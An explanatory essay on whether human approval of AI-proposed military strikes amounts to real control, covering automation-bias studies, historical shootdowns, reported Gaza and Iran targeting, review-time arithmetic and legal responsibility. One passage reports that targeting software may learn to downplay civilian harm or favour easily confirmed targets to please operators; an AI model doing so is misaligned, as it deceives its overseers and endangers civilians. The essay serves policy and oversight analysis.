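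Much of the rest probably depends on how sure people were of their own judgement. They gave way to the robot most often when they had only a fading memory to go on, and labels had no clear effect when they could see the scene for themselves. Holbrook and colleagues let people think for as long as they liked, so people can give way without time pressure. In the aircraft survey, people changed slightly more answers in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and a more obscured picture, so it's unclear which mattered.

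High stakes don't reliably make people resist a machine. Participants who were reminded about dead children still yielded to a robot whose advice was random. But they were less likely to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that they were reluctant to kill. In the Israeli study, rejecting the machine's proposal also meant not killing anyone, so people could have rejected it out of distrust of the machine or reluctance to kill. Comparing machine proposals with human ones helps to separate the two motives. Another useful test would have the machine recommend calling off a strike that an officer already favours. An officer who distrusts machines would tend to ignore that advice, while one who is reluctant to kill would tend to follow it.

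The same officer can therefore show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. The officer may accept the label "hostile" on a truck even though the video shows a farmer loading it with hay, and an hour later reject a correct proposal to bomb a house because it came with no explanation. Telling the officer to trust the machine less would reduce the first mistake but make the second more common. Showing the evidence about each target more clearly could reduce both.

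Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see an AI's recommendation. This may help when people have information to consider, but participants in the researchers' experiments answered before the robot spoke and still reversed most of the answers it disputed.

### Hundreds of decisions

None of these experiments measured what happens when an officer reviews hundreds of proposals from a system that is nearly always right, as officers might in a campaign like those in Gaza or Iran. The aircraft task had ten rounds and the robot task twelve, and about half the advice was wrong. At that rate, a person who checks the advice soon finds an error. An officer whose system is wrong 2% of the time may check dozens of proposals without finding an error, and may reasonably start to check less.

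A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people followed more wrong advice from consistently accurate automation than from automation whose accuracy varied. The low rate among the cadets may therefore not last through a long shift with a good system.

The experiments also didn't test whether people overlook a target or a danger because the software didn't point it out, which may be a common mistake in practice. Kahn and colleagues say their design couldn't detect this mistake because participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice. None of the experiments tested a team whose commander had told it to trust the system.

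The missing experiment would use officers who approve strikes as part of their job, and targets whose true identity the researchers know. It would count both the unlawful targets the officers approved and the lawful ones they rejected. The same proposals would come sometimes from a machine and sometimes from an analyst. The sessions would have to be long, because if 2% of the proposals were wrong, a session of twelve would contain no errors about four times in five.

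## Whether approving an attack amounts to controlling it: cases from combat

No experiment has run sessions that long, but wars have. Those wars have led some critics to doubt that approving an attack gives a person control over it. On this third view, approval is control only if the operator has time to examine the target, evidence that didn't come from the software, and the freedom to refuse. Otherwise the operator is in effect signing off on the software's decision. Witnesses told Congress much the same in September 2026, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

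*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. Kahn, who helped to run the aircraft experiments, gives the example of an F/A-18 launched by catapult from an aircraft carrier. The pilot remains responsible for the aircraft but keeps both hands off the stick, because the computer sets the angle of climb better and a correction by the pilot would make a crash more likely. Kahn wants armed forces to rely on testing, training and doctrine instead of mandatory approval. But targeting is harder to test than a launch, because engineers learn within seconds whether a launch has worked, while an army may never learn what was in a truck it bombed.

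In *Military AI*, Oktenli applies the argument to confidence scores. An operator who sees "87%" can't tell whether testers ever tried the system on similar cases. If the operator defers to the number, the records will show a person as the decision-maker, even though the machine in effect decided. Oktenli wants every score to come with the conditions in which testers validated it, and the system to lose authority automatically outside those conditions.

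### Options the operator never sees

Suppose software examines five vehicles near the farm and sends the operator only the one it ranks highest. Even a sceptical operator who studies that vehicle carefully may never learn that another, a kilometre away, was more likely to be the rocket launcher the commander wanted, because the operator has nothing to compare the proposal with. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) distinguishes this from automation bias, in which people can see the alternatives but give them too little weight.

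Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, saw a version of this in an exercise. An AI system was watching a hotel's cameras for a particular man, who left by a side door with his head down, wearing a simple disguise. The system gave that camera's pictures low priority and ranked better matches from elsewhere above them. An analyst found the man only after another sensor suggested that he had left. The analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk.

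Talbert's main remedy is for doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations and alternative targets. Talbert also suggests that one person should find a target and another authorise the attack, and that whoever authorises it should write one sentence explaining it. A further suggestion is to hide the confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement, but the robot experiments suggest that this may achieve little by itself.

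### Software that recommends but does not fire

Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that only recommends targets. The directive's testing rules therefore apply to a drone that selects and attacks a truck, but not to a program that selects the same truck and sends its coordinates to a bomber crew, although the driver is in the same danger.

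They blame the gap on an assumption that such software leaves human judgement intact because a person still orders the attack. In their view, the software has already shaped the decision by then. For example, it may have learned to prefer targets that are easy to confirm over more important ones, or to play down civilian harm because operators like to hear that a plan will work. Researchers have seen such failures in experiments with advanced AI models. This is a reason to test for them, but it is not evidence that the failures have caused a wrong attack.

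According to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), American procedure still requires legal advisers to review every target, whether or not AI proposed it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, to approve it. These checks apply to individual targets and don't measure how often the software is wrong. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending the directive to this software, requiring a legal review of it, and having operators carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage.

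### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis combat system accurately recorded the aircraft's position, height and transponder code, but could not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to. The report therefore only partly supports retellings in which Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew overruled it.

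| Time after detection | What the sensors recorded | What the captain heard or did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 min | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away, just after take-off | Was fighting Iranian gunboats |
| About 3 min | A civilian transponder code, and a single reading of a military one | Heard that an Iranian F-14 fighter was approaching |
| About 5 min | Aircraft 20 miles away, climbing through 10,000 feet, no radar emissions | Had permission to fire but held back |
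| Just before 7 min | Still climbing | Heard that it was descending and speeding up |
| 7 min 5 s | Still climbing | Turned the firing key |

The military code probably came from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners and fighters shared. An operator had pointed the transponder query at the airfield, and it didn't follow the airliner automatically. He announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label into the system, where it looked as authoritative as the measurements. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. A sailor checked the flight schedule but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the time zones differed, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-020-1*.

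The base rate should have made the crew more doubtful that the aircraft was a fighter. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, while F-14s had flown about one patrol a day from there over the previous eight days. Other military aircraft also used the field, and the gunfight made an attack more likely than usual, so these numbers don't prove that the captain should have assumed the aircraft was an airliner, but one stray signal was weak evidence that it was a fighter.

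The captain, Will Rogers, had less than a minute for the final decision. He was free to refuse, and had already held fire at 20 miles because the aircraft gave off no radar signals. But he lacked correct information about its height. The large screens in front of him couldn't show height as it changed, so he relied on an officer who repeated a petty officer's shouted reports. That officer could have seen that the aircraft was climbing by looking at the console in front of him.

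The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the last report of a descent mattered. General George Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, given the other uncertainties and the very short time left. He also thought the mistaken F-14 label made little difference, because the crew would still have treated the aircraft as "assumed hostile" without it. Both men defended the captain and belonged to the organisation under investigation. Crowe nevertheless recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft is ascending or descending.

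### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing its two crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. Talbert says the Patriot crews trusted the system's automatic threat classifications over human observations that contradicted them.

The British board of inquiry into the Tornado, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, reported that the crew's screen showed a radar-seeking missile coming straight at them. They sent a friend-or-foe query and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace because their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited,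 the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

In the Tornado case, a person approved the attack but had hardly any evidence except the classification. In the F/A-18 case, the system had reported a ballistic missile, and according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. They were in auto-fire mode, so the order let the system fire even though nobody had decided to shoot at that target.

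### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's army has used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that AI-assisted targeting had produced 100 new targets a day in the fighting of May 2021, up from about 50 per year. The army has said that an analyst compares the Gospel's recommendations with his or her own identification of targets.

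Six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that the Lavender targeting system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The magazine +972 published his investigation in April 2024. The army had checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 10% had been marked wrongly, including police officers, relatives of militants, and men who shared a militant's name. According to these sources, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

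The army denied this, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The sources were anonymous and the denial came from the accused party, so neither account is enough to establish what happened. Talbert also calls the reporting politically contested.

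If the officers' account is right, the review was little more than a formality, whatever the exact error rate. Checking that a target is a man can reveal that the software marked a woman by mistake, but not that it marked a policeman or a man who shares a real target's name.

### Iran and the Minab school, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air war against Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab. AP (2026) reported more than 100 children killed, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

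The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016, and that satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. Officers at Central Command, which ran the war, set the missile's coordinates using Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building a military target, according to preliminary findings that people briefed on the military's investigation described in March. A similar failure led to the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people.

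Later reports suggest that the decision-makers had received warnings. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed database alerts that the intelligence was badly out of date, for the sake of "expediency" (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) cites reports that an analyst had questioned the data on the building as early as 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays Los Angeles Times reporting on a missed note from an analyst and unconnected computer systems.

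If these accounts are right, the people who approved the strike had far more time than Captain Rogers. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that the school's site would probably have been on a list compiled over decades, and that a last human check was expected 24 to 48 hours before the attack. The system also included the warning about uncertainty, but commanders could go ahead without responding to it.

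Nobody has publicly established that AI helped choose the school, though it played a large role in the campaign. According to The Washington Post, Palantir's targeting platform, Maven, suggested targets, ranked them and supplied their coordinates, and the American version used Anthropic's Claude. The Post could not determine whether Maven had proposed or ranked the school. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. As of early July, Central Command had not released the findings it received in April.

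Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible, but only if someone asks the software to look. In the usual practice Albergotti describes, a reviewer who notices something odd about a target has a computer compare old and new images of it. It might work better if software first compared images of every target on the list, then sent people those where a wall, gate or playground had appeared.

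Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the campaign that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A human may have made the final decision at Minab, but the school was still hit. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, blames the Pentagon's practices, whether or not AI was involved, and lists earlier mistaken strikes in Afghanistan. The Pentagon also had fewer people to object to such strikes. NHPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth had sharply cut the office that Congress created to prevent them.

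### How many minutes per target

Cooper's assurance would mean more if we knew how long those humans had. If N proposals arrive each hour and R reviewers are on duty, each looking at different targets, the average time for each is

minutes per proposal = 60 × R / N

The Decoder reports that AI tools suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. If people reviewed them at an even rate over 24 hours, N would be about 42:

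| Reviewers on duty | Minutes per proposal |
|---|---|
| 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 14 |
| 21 | 30 |
| 42 | 60 |

Keeping 21 reviewers on duty around the clock takes 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Proposals also tend to arrive in bursts. If half of them came within four hours, the 21 reviewers would have 10 minutes for each instead of 30. The rule that Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose would add to the work, because three stages of review at 10 minutes each would again require 21 reviewers at all times. These figures don't show how long American officers spent on reviews, since the number of reviewers isn't public and the officers could have examined many targets before the war.

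At the Gospel's reported rate of 100 targets a day, ten analysts working eight hours could spend 48 minutes on each target, so the rate alone would not force anyone to hurry. Lavender's reported 37,000 names would take 20 officers less than two working days at 20 seconds each, but almost four months at 30 minutes each. An army that wants to attack thousands of people within weeks must therefore hire many more reviewers, accept fewer targets or let the review become a formality.

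Re-checking only the doubtful targets takes much less time. If 200 of the 1,000 first-day targets in Iran carried an alert about old data, and comparing new images with old ones took half an hour per target, the work would take 100 hours, or one shift for 13 analysts.

### What made the review real or nominal

More time would not have been enough to prevent all of these attacks:

| Case | Time to decide | What could have exposed the error | Why it did not |
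|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | Under a minute | The height on a nearby console | The officer relied on spoken reports |
| Tornado | About a minute | A wider air picture, or a short wait | Missing equipment, and training to fire early |
| Lavender, as reported | About 20 seconds | The intelligence behind the label | Officers mainly checked the target's sex |
| Minab, as reported | At least a day | Recent images, alerts and an analyst's note | Commanders bypassed the alerts, and the note didn't reach them |

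The useful check on the *Vincennes* would have taken a second or two, while at Minab there was time for a proper check but nothing forced anyone to do it. Time matters mainly because a reviewer needs enough to consult evidence that the software, or the person who entered the label, didn't use. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes earlier American safeguards that required several sources of intelligence and confirmation before approval. Such a rule helps only if the sources are independent, since three reports copied from the same old database entry amount to one source.

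Freedom to refuse is harder to document. Captain Rogers plainly had it. The analyst who doubted the Minab entry could record a concern but apparently couldn't take the building off the list. Fear for their careers may also discourage analysts from objecting. Cohen reports that Hegseth and the White House were angry when the Defense Intelligence Agency contradicted the president about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and that the agency's director later lost his job. That dispute was about damage after an attack, so it is only indirect evidence about whether analysts felt free to question a target beforehand.

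Even if the critics are right that the check is poor, it may still be better than none. When Rogers held fire at 20 miles, he left time for a correct report of the aircraft's height, which might have saved it. Even a 20-second look may stop some wrongful attacks. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them unlawful, and hurried reviewers catch 20 of those. Removing the reviewers would raise the number of unlawful attacks from 80 to 100.

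The reply holds as long as the check doesn't encourage commanders to attack more. If they feel safe enough to accept 1,500 proposals of the same quality, the same reviewers will let through 120 unlawful targets. A check that catches a share k of the errors reduces the number of wrongful attacks only if the number of proposals grows by a factor of less than 1 / (1 − k), which is 1.25 for a check that catches 20%. The additional attacks would also hit more lawful targets, and a commander might think this justifies the additional wrongful attacks, but could not then say that the review protected civilians.

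Armed forces could test how many errors their reviewers catch, much as airport security services add fake images of weapons to luggage scans to test whether staff notice them. An army could put 50 known schools, clinics and farm trucks into the review queue, labelled as military targets, with a lock to keep their coordinates from ever reaching a weapon. If reviewers working at their normal speed reject 45 of them, the approval step is stopping most such errors, but if they reject only five, it is mostly a formality.

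## Who answers for a wrong attack

If an operator's approval is mostly a formality, it seems unfair to blame the operator for a wrong attack. But removing the operator may leave nobody to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a wrongful harm for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. The gap can arise with or without human approval. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, finds it both when an algorithm carries out the attack and when a person relies on an algorithm, because in either case there may be nobody with the guilty mind that the crime requires.

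Whether a particular attack leaves a gap depends on the kind of answer people want:

| Kind of responsibility | What someone would have to show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | A person had some control and should have acted differently | Criticism, guilt, loss of trust |
| Criminal guilt | A person did a forbidden act in the state of mind that the crime requires | Prison |
| Command responsibility | A superior failed to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that the superior knew or should have known about | Prison |
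| State responsibility | A state's forces broke international law | Apology or compensation |
| Maker's liability | A company's defective or careless work caused the harm | Damages |

A state can compensate the families of people killed in an attack that no court has punished. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without accepting legal liability.

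### Sparrow's argument

The best-known argument for a gap comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, controlled by advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine hasn't made a mistake. It has reasons of its own, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow then argues as follows:

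1. It must be possible to hold someone responsible for deaths in a just war. We owe our enemies at least that much respect, and the rules of war also need people to whom they apply.
2. The programmers aren't responsible if they warned the buyer that the machine might attack the wrong targets. They also aren't responsible for choices that they could neither predict nor control, just as parents don't answer for their grown children.
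3. The commander accepts a risk by sending the machine into battle. But the more the machine chooses its own targets, the less the commander controls what it does, and the less fair it is to blame the commander.
4. The machine can't be responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires something that can suffer.
5. Nobody else is left, so using such a machine in war is wrong.

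Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control but don't understand enough to bear the blame themselves.

The drone over the farmland is a much simpler machine, with no reasons of its own, that applies a limit a person set. Sparrow accepts that existing weapons of this kind are like long-range artillery, whose users answer for shells that land in the wrong place. A commander who lets the drone attack at 95% confidence has likewise accepted a known risk, if the 95% is accurate. Sparrow's worry applies again when the score is wrong in a way the commander could not have discovered.

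It can be unclear who is responsible for a wrong attack even when a human approved it. Sparrow discusses fighter pilots whose displays use artificial intelligence to label other aircraft as friend or foe. If a label is wrong, there is still a question of who was responsible for it.

### Can someone else answer, or is the gap tolerable?

*Autonomous Weapon Systems - An Alleged Responsibility Gap* argues that programmers have more control than Sparrow allows, because they decide when and how a weapon learns from experience and can predict its behaviour in broad terms. This fits the drone, whose engineers know that it will mislabel some trucks, though not which ones. But knowing about a risk makes them blameworthy only if the risk was too large or they hid it.

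In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility, in advance, for whatever autonomous weapons do. If a weapon killed a farmer by mistake, the farmer's family would then have someone who must explain, apologise and perhaps resign. Accepting responsibility this way couldn't produce a criminal conviction, though, because agreeing to take the blame isn't the same as intending to kill.

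A state or an armed force can also answer for an attack as a group, even if each member's part in it was small. Rebecca Crootof argues in *War Torts* (2016) that if nobody acted wilfully, an autonomous weapon's violation of the laws of war may not be a war crime. Crootof proposes the category of "war torts", serious violations for which the state would answer. Compensation from public funds does little to deter a careless individual, but the state can pay it without identifying anyone who was careless.

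Others think some gap is tolerable. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller points out that soldiers who attack civilians by honest mistake already commit no crime. He considers autonomous weapons a concern only if they widen the existing gap.

Whether autonomous weapons widen the gap depends on how one measures it. Suppose soldiers make 50 wrong attacks, of which five are somebody's fault, while weapons doing the same job make 20, none of which is anybody's fault. The weapons leave fewer wrong attacks with nobody to blame (20 instead of 45), but these are a larger share of the total (100% instead of 90%). Heller's argument is strongest if the number matters. Sparrow would probably care more about the share, because he accepts occasional accidents but objects to weapons that by their nature typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

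Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies to Heller that nobody can make this comparison properly, because statistics on soldiers' mistakes are lacking and human and machine errors contribute to each other. Bo also objects to treating today's accountability gap as inevitable, since armed forces can use the word "mistake" to cover failures in how they choose targets. Both objections are sound, but they are reasons to investigate both human and machine mistakes better.

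In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) go further than Heller and deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question about these weapons. If they are right, a responsibility gap would not by itself make the weapons wrong to use, though the victims' families would still have reason to want an answer.

### Two conditions for meaningful control

Campaigners and many governments want "meaningful human control" partly to prevent such gaps. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions for such control, which they call tracking and tracing.

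Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If the commander wants to spare farmers, the drone must behave differently when the truck belongs to a farmer. A record of correct behavior isn't enough. The paper describes a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

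Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is able to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and also understands that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects.

A system can fail the tracing condition even when everyone means well. Suppose the drone's engineers know that its scores are too high in winter but assume that the commander is responsible for deciding when to use it. The commander accepts that responsibility but doesn't know about the error, so no one has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this as a responsibility gap. The remedy here is fairly simple. The engineers must tell the commander about the winter error in terms the commander can use.

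The two conditions don't require a person to approve each attack. A drone that attacks by itself in a well-chosen area could meet them, while a system with a poorly informed operator could fail them. Control also doesn't guarantee good conduct, since a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon against a village has control over the weapon. The theory's main weakness is that it doesn't specify how reliably a system must track human reasons, so two people could accept the theory and still disagree about whether the drone meets the conditions.

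### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite problem to a gap in responsibility. A human operator with little control takes the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's examples include the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who wrongly raised the nose and stalled the aircraft. The stall became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and was replacing them, but American news reports focused on the pilots. After the partial meltdown at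 the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers similarly blamed operators whose control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level.

Operators aren't always blamed when a machine fails. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had been working for months before the accidents became widely known.

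Elish studies public blame rather than legal liability, and a few well-known accidents can't show how common the pattern is. The pilots also made mistakes. But the timing of the Therac-25 case suggests a danger for drone operators. An army can find out within hours who approved a strike, but may need months to establish that the score on the screen was wrong.

Working with a machine can also make people feel less responsible than they should. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, call this a "moral buffer". An operator could feel this way before a strike and still be blamed more than is fair afterwards.

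### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, even if the attack kills no one. Article 30 generally requires both intent and knowledge for a conviction. Under the article, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". An operator who honestly mistakes a farmer's truck for an enemy vehicle has neither the intent nor the knowledge.

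The difficult cases involve people who suspect that they may be wrong. Lawyers distinguish several states of mind:

- **Direct intent:** the operator wants to kill the farmer.
- **Indirect intent:** the operator is practically certain that the driver is a farmer and approves the attack anyway.
- **Recklessness:** the operator sees a real risk that the driver is a farmer and takes it without good reason. Civil-law countries have a related idea, *dolus eventualis*, in which the person foresees the harm and accepts it.
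- **Negligence:** the operator fails to notice a risk that a careful person would have seen.

According to SIPRI's 2022 study of human responsibility for autonomous weapons, direct or indirect intent is enough for criminal responsibility under both the Rome Statute and Additional Protocol I, and negligence is not enough under either. The treaties may differ on recklessness. The Protocol requires the attacker to act "wilfully", and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in *Strugar* and *Karadžić* that this includes recklessness. Many scholars think Article 30 of the Rome Statute excludes recklessness. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reads the International Criminal Court's *Katanga* case as confirming this and as also excluding *dolus eventualis*. SIPRI treats *dolus eventualis* as an open question, partly because the Statute's article on war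 crimes uses its own word, "intentionally".

A court could consider a known error rate for a single attack or across many. Suppose tests show that 3% of the drone's attacks hit the wrong target. The commander can reasonably expect any single attack to hit the right target. But over 100 attacks, the chance of at least one wrong one is about 95% if the errors are independent, and over 1,000 attacks about 30 will be wrong. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew civilians would be hit in the ordinary course of events.

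The defence could argue that the crime is directing an attack against civilians, and that the commander directed every attack against enemy vehicles. That argument seems stronger at 3%, because otherwise almost anyone who commanded a long campaign with imperfect intelligence would be a criminal. It would be much weaker at 50%, when the weapon might count as indiscriminate. Bo notes that states haven't agreed what error rate is too high.

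A recorded threshold is mainly relevant to recklessness. A commander who signed a 60% threshold can't easily deny foreseeing that up to 40 in 100 attacks at that score would be wrong. The prosecutor would still have to show that the risk was unjustified, and the commander's written reasons could help either side.

A commander who never asks for the error rate may be only negligent, and so safer from prosecution than one who asks and goes ahead. This gives commanders a reason not to ask. Armed forces can reduce this incentive by making it a disciplinary offence to set a threshold without reading the test results.

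Even a rule against recklessness would miss many cases. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, which summarises an earlier article by Bo, says that *dolus eventualis* could still not be enough in most cases where people and machines choose targets together, because the machine changes what people perceive. An operator who sees "97%" may never seriously consider that the truck could be a farmer's. Courts have not yet tested any of this. When Bo wrote in 2025, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI targeting software.

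### Commanders and their "digital subordinates"

A commander who orders an attack on civilians is directly guilty of that attack. Command responsibility is a separate doctrine that covers crimes subordinates commit. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, divide it into four elements: a relationship between superior and subordinate, actual or expected knowledge, a duty to prevent or repress the crime, and a causal link.

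Command responsibility is attractive here because a prosecutor can rely on what the commander should have known. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, would apply it to AI systems, even highly autonomous ones, as "digital subordinates". But Rethinking SLIC points out that command responsibility requires an underlying crime, and a robot that can't form intent may be unable to commit one. The title of Spadaro's article, *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023), summarizes the objection.

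Courts could stretch the doctrine or legislators could change it. A new offence of carelessly deploying an autonomous weapon would be clearer, because a prosecutor would have to prove only what the commander did and knew, without treating the drone as if it had committed a crime.

### States and makers

Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, but a wrong strike doesn't necessarily break the law. SIPRI contrasts two governments' views. The United States holds that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL [international humanitarian law] as such". Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and harm that their autonomous weapons cause, including through malfunctions. Whether a wrong strike breaks the law may depend on how much care the state's forces had to take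 and whether they took it.

Suing the manufacturer is also difficult, at least in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from design-defect claims if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned of dangers it knew about but the government didn't. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued both the government and companies that helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected their claims because the shooting was a combat activity. A company that hides a known calibration fault would lose the protection of *Boyle*, but it might still avoid liability under the reasoning in *Koohi*.

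### One farmer, three strikes

Suppose a strike kills a farmer in his truck, and the attacking state has joined both the Rome Statute and Additional Protocol I. In the first version of this case, the software proposes any target that it rates more than 60% likely to be legitimate, and an operator approves this one at 62%, which is an accurate estimate. In the second, an operator approves it at 97%. In the third, the drone attacks without human approval at 97%, above its threshold of 95%.

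Both scores of 97% are too high. Engineers tested the classifier only in summer, and in snow 70% of vehicles with that score are hostile.

| | Approved at 62% | Approved at an inflated 97% | Automatic at an inflated 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | Discipline, and possibly a charge of recklessness | Probably nothing, unless other evidence pointed to a farmer | Nothing for choosing the target, but perhaps something for failing to stop the drone |
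| **Commander** | Blame for encouraging weak approvals, and possibly command responsibility | Blame or guilt if aware of the winter problem | The same, with a more direct link to the attack |
| **Tester** | Nothing, since the score was accurate | Discipline for careless testing | Discipline for careless testing |
| **Maker** | Probably nothing | Damages, where the law allows a claim | Damages, where the law allows a claim |
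| **State** | Probably a breach of the duty to verify | Disputed if it counts as a malfunction | Disputed if it counts as a malfunction |

At 62%, the operator knew there was a 38% chance of attacking a civilian. An imminent rocket launch from the same field might justify that risk, but a parked truck would not. If the operator had no good reason and no further evidence, a court that follows the Yugoslavia tribunal could find recklessness. A conviction under the Rome Statute is much less likely, because 38% is far from practical certainty.

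The commander's 60% limit only determines what the operators see, so it isn't reckless in itself. It becomes a problem if the commander tells them to approve whatever appears, or notices them doing this and lets them continue. Command responsibility fits this strike best, because a human subordinate may have committed a crime.

The operator who approved at 97% thought the risk was 3% when it was 30%. That is an honest mistake, and if the operator committed no crime, the commander can't be guilty of failing to prevent one. The commander could still be personally guilty if he or she ignored a warning about snow in a test report. A tester who knowingly certified false scores deserves serious blame. It is less clear whether a war-crimes court could convict the tester, and Bo lists the criminal responsibility of programmers and legal reviewers as unsettled. This strike is also the one most likely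 to produce a moral crumple zone, because the operator's name is on the approval.

In the automatic strike, it isn't even clear who "directed" the attack. Bo cites the lawyer Paola Gaeta, who doubts whether an attack caused by a system's failure counts as the act of its user or commander. The commander chose the threshold, the area and the season, and so is still the obvious person to question. An operator who saw the farmer and had a working stop button might be guilty of failing to use it. But the delegates who drafted the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about failures to act, so the operator's guilt is unsettled too. If jamming had disabled the button, the operator could not have stopped the attack.

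If the 97% had been accurate, the farmer's death would have been one of the three errors expected in every 100 such attacks, and perhaps nobody would have done anything wrong. The case for compensation without proof of fault is strongest here, because the state accepted the error rate in return for a military advantage and the farmer's family never agreed to it.

### The standard for acting on AI advice

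Here too, the usual legal test is what a reasonable commander would have done. SIPRI says commanders may assume that the people who built and tested a weapon did so in good faith. But if the manual limits the drone to summer use and the commander flies it over snow, a court could treat that as evidence of what the commander knew or intended.

Soldiers want more precise guidance than this. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, describes a commander with 90 seconds to authorise a strike on a target that an ally's software has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. According to the article, published Australian doctrine doesn't yet define the standard that applies, so the commander has to invent a procedure on the spot and ask whether to follow the ally's standard or Australia's.

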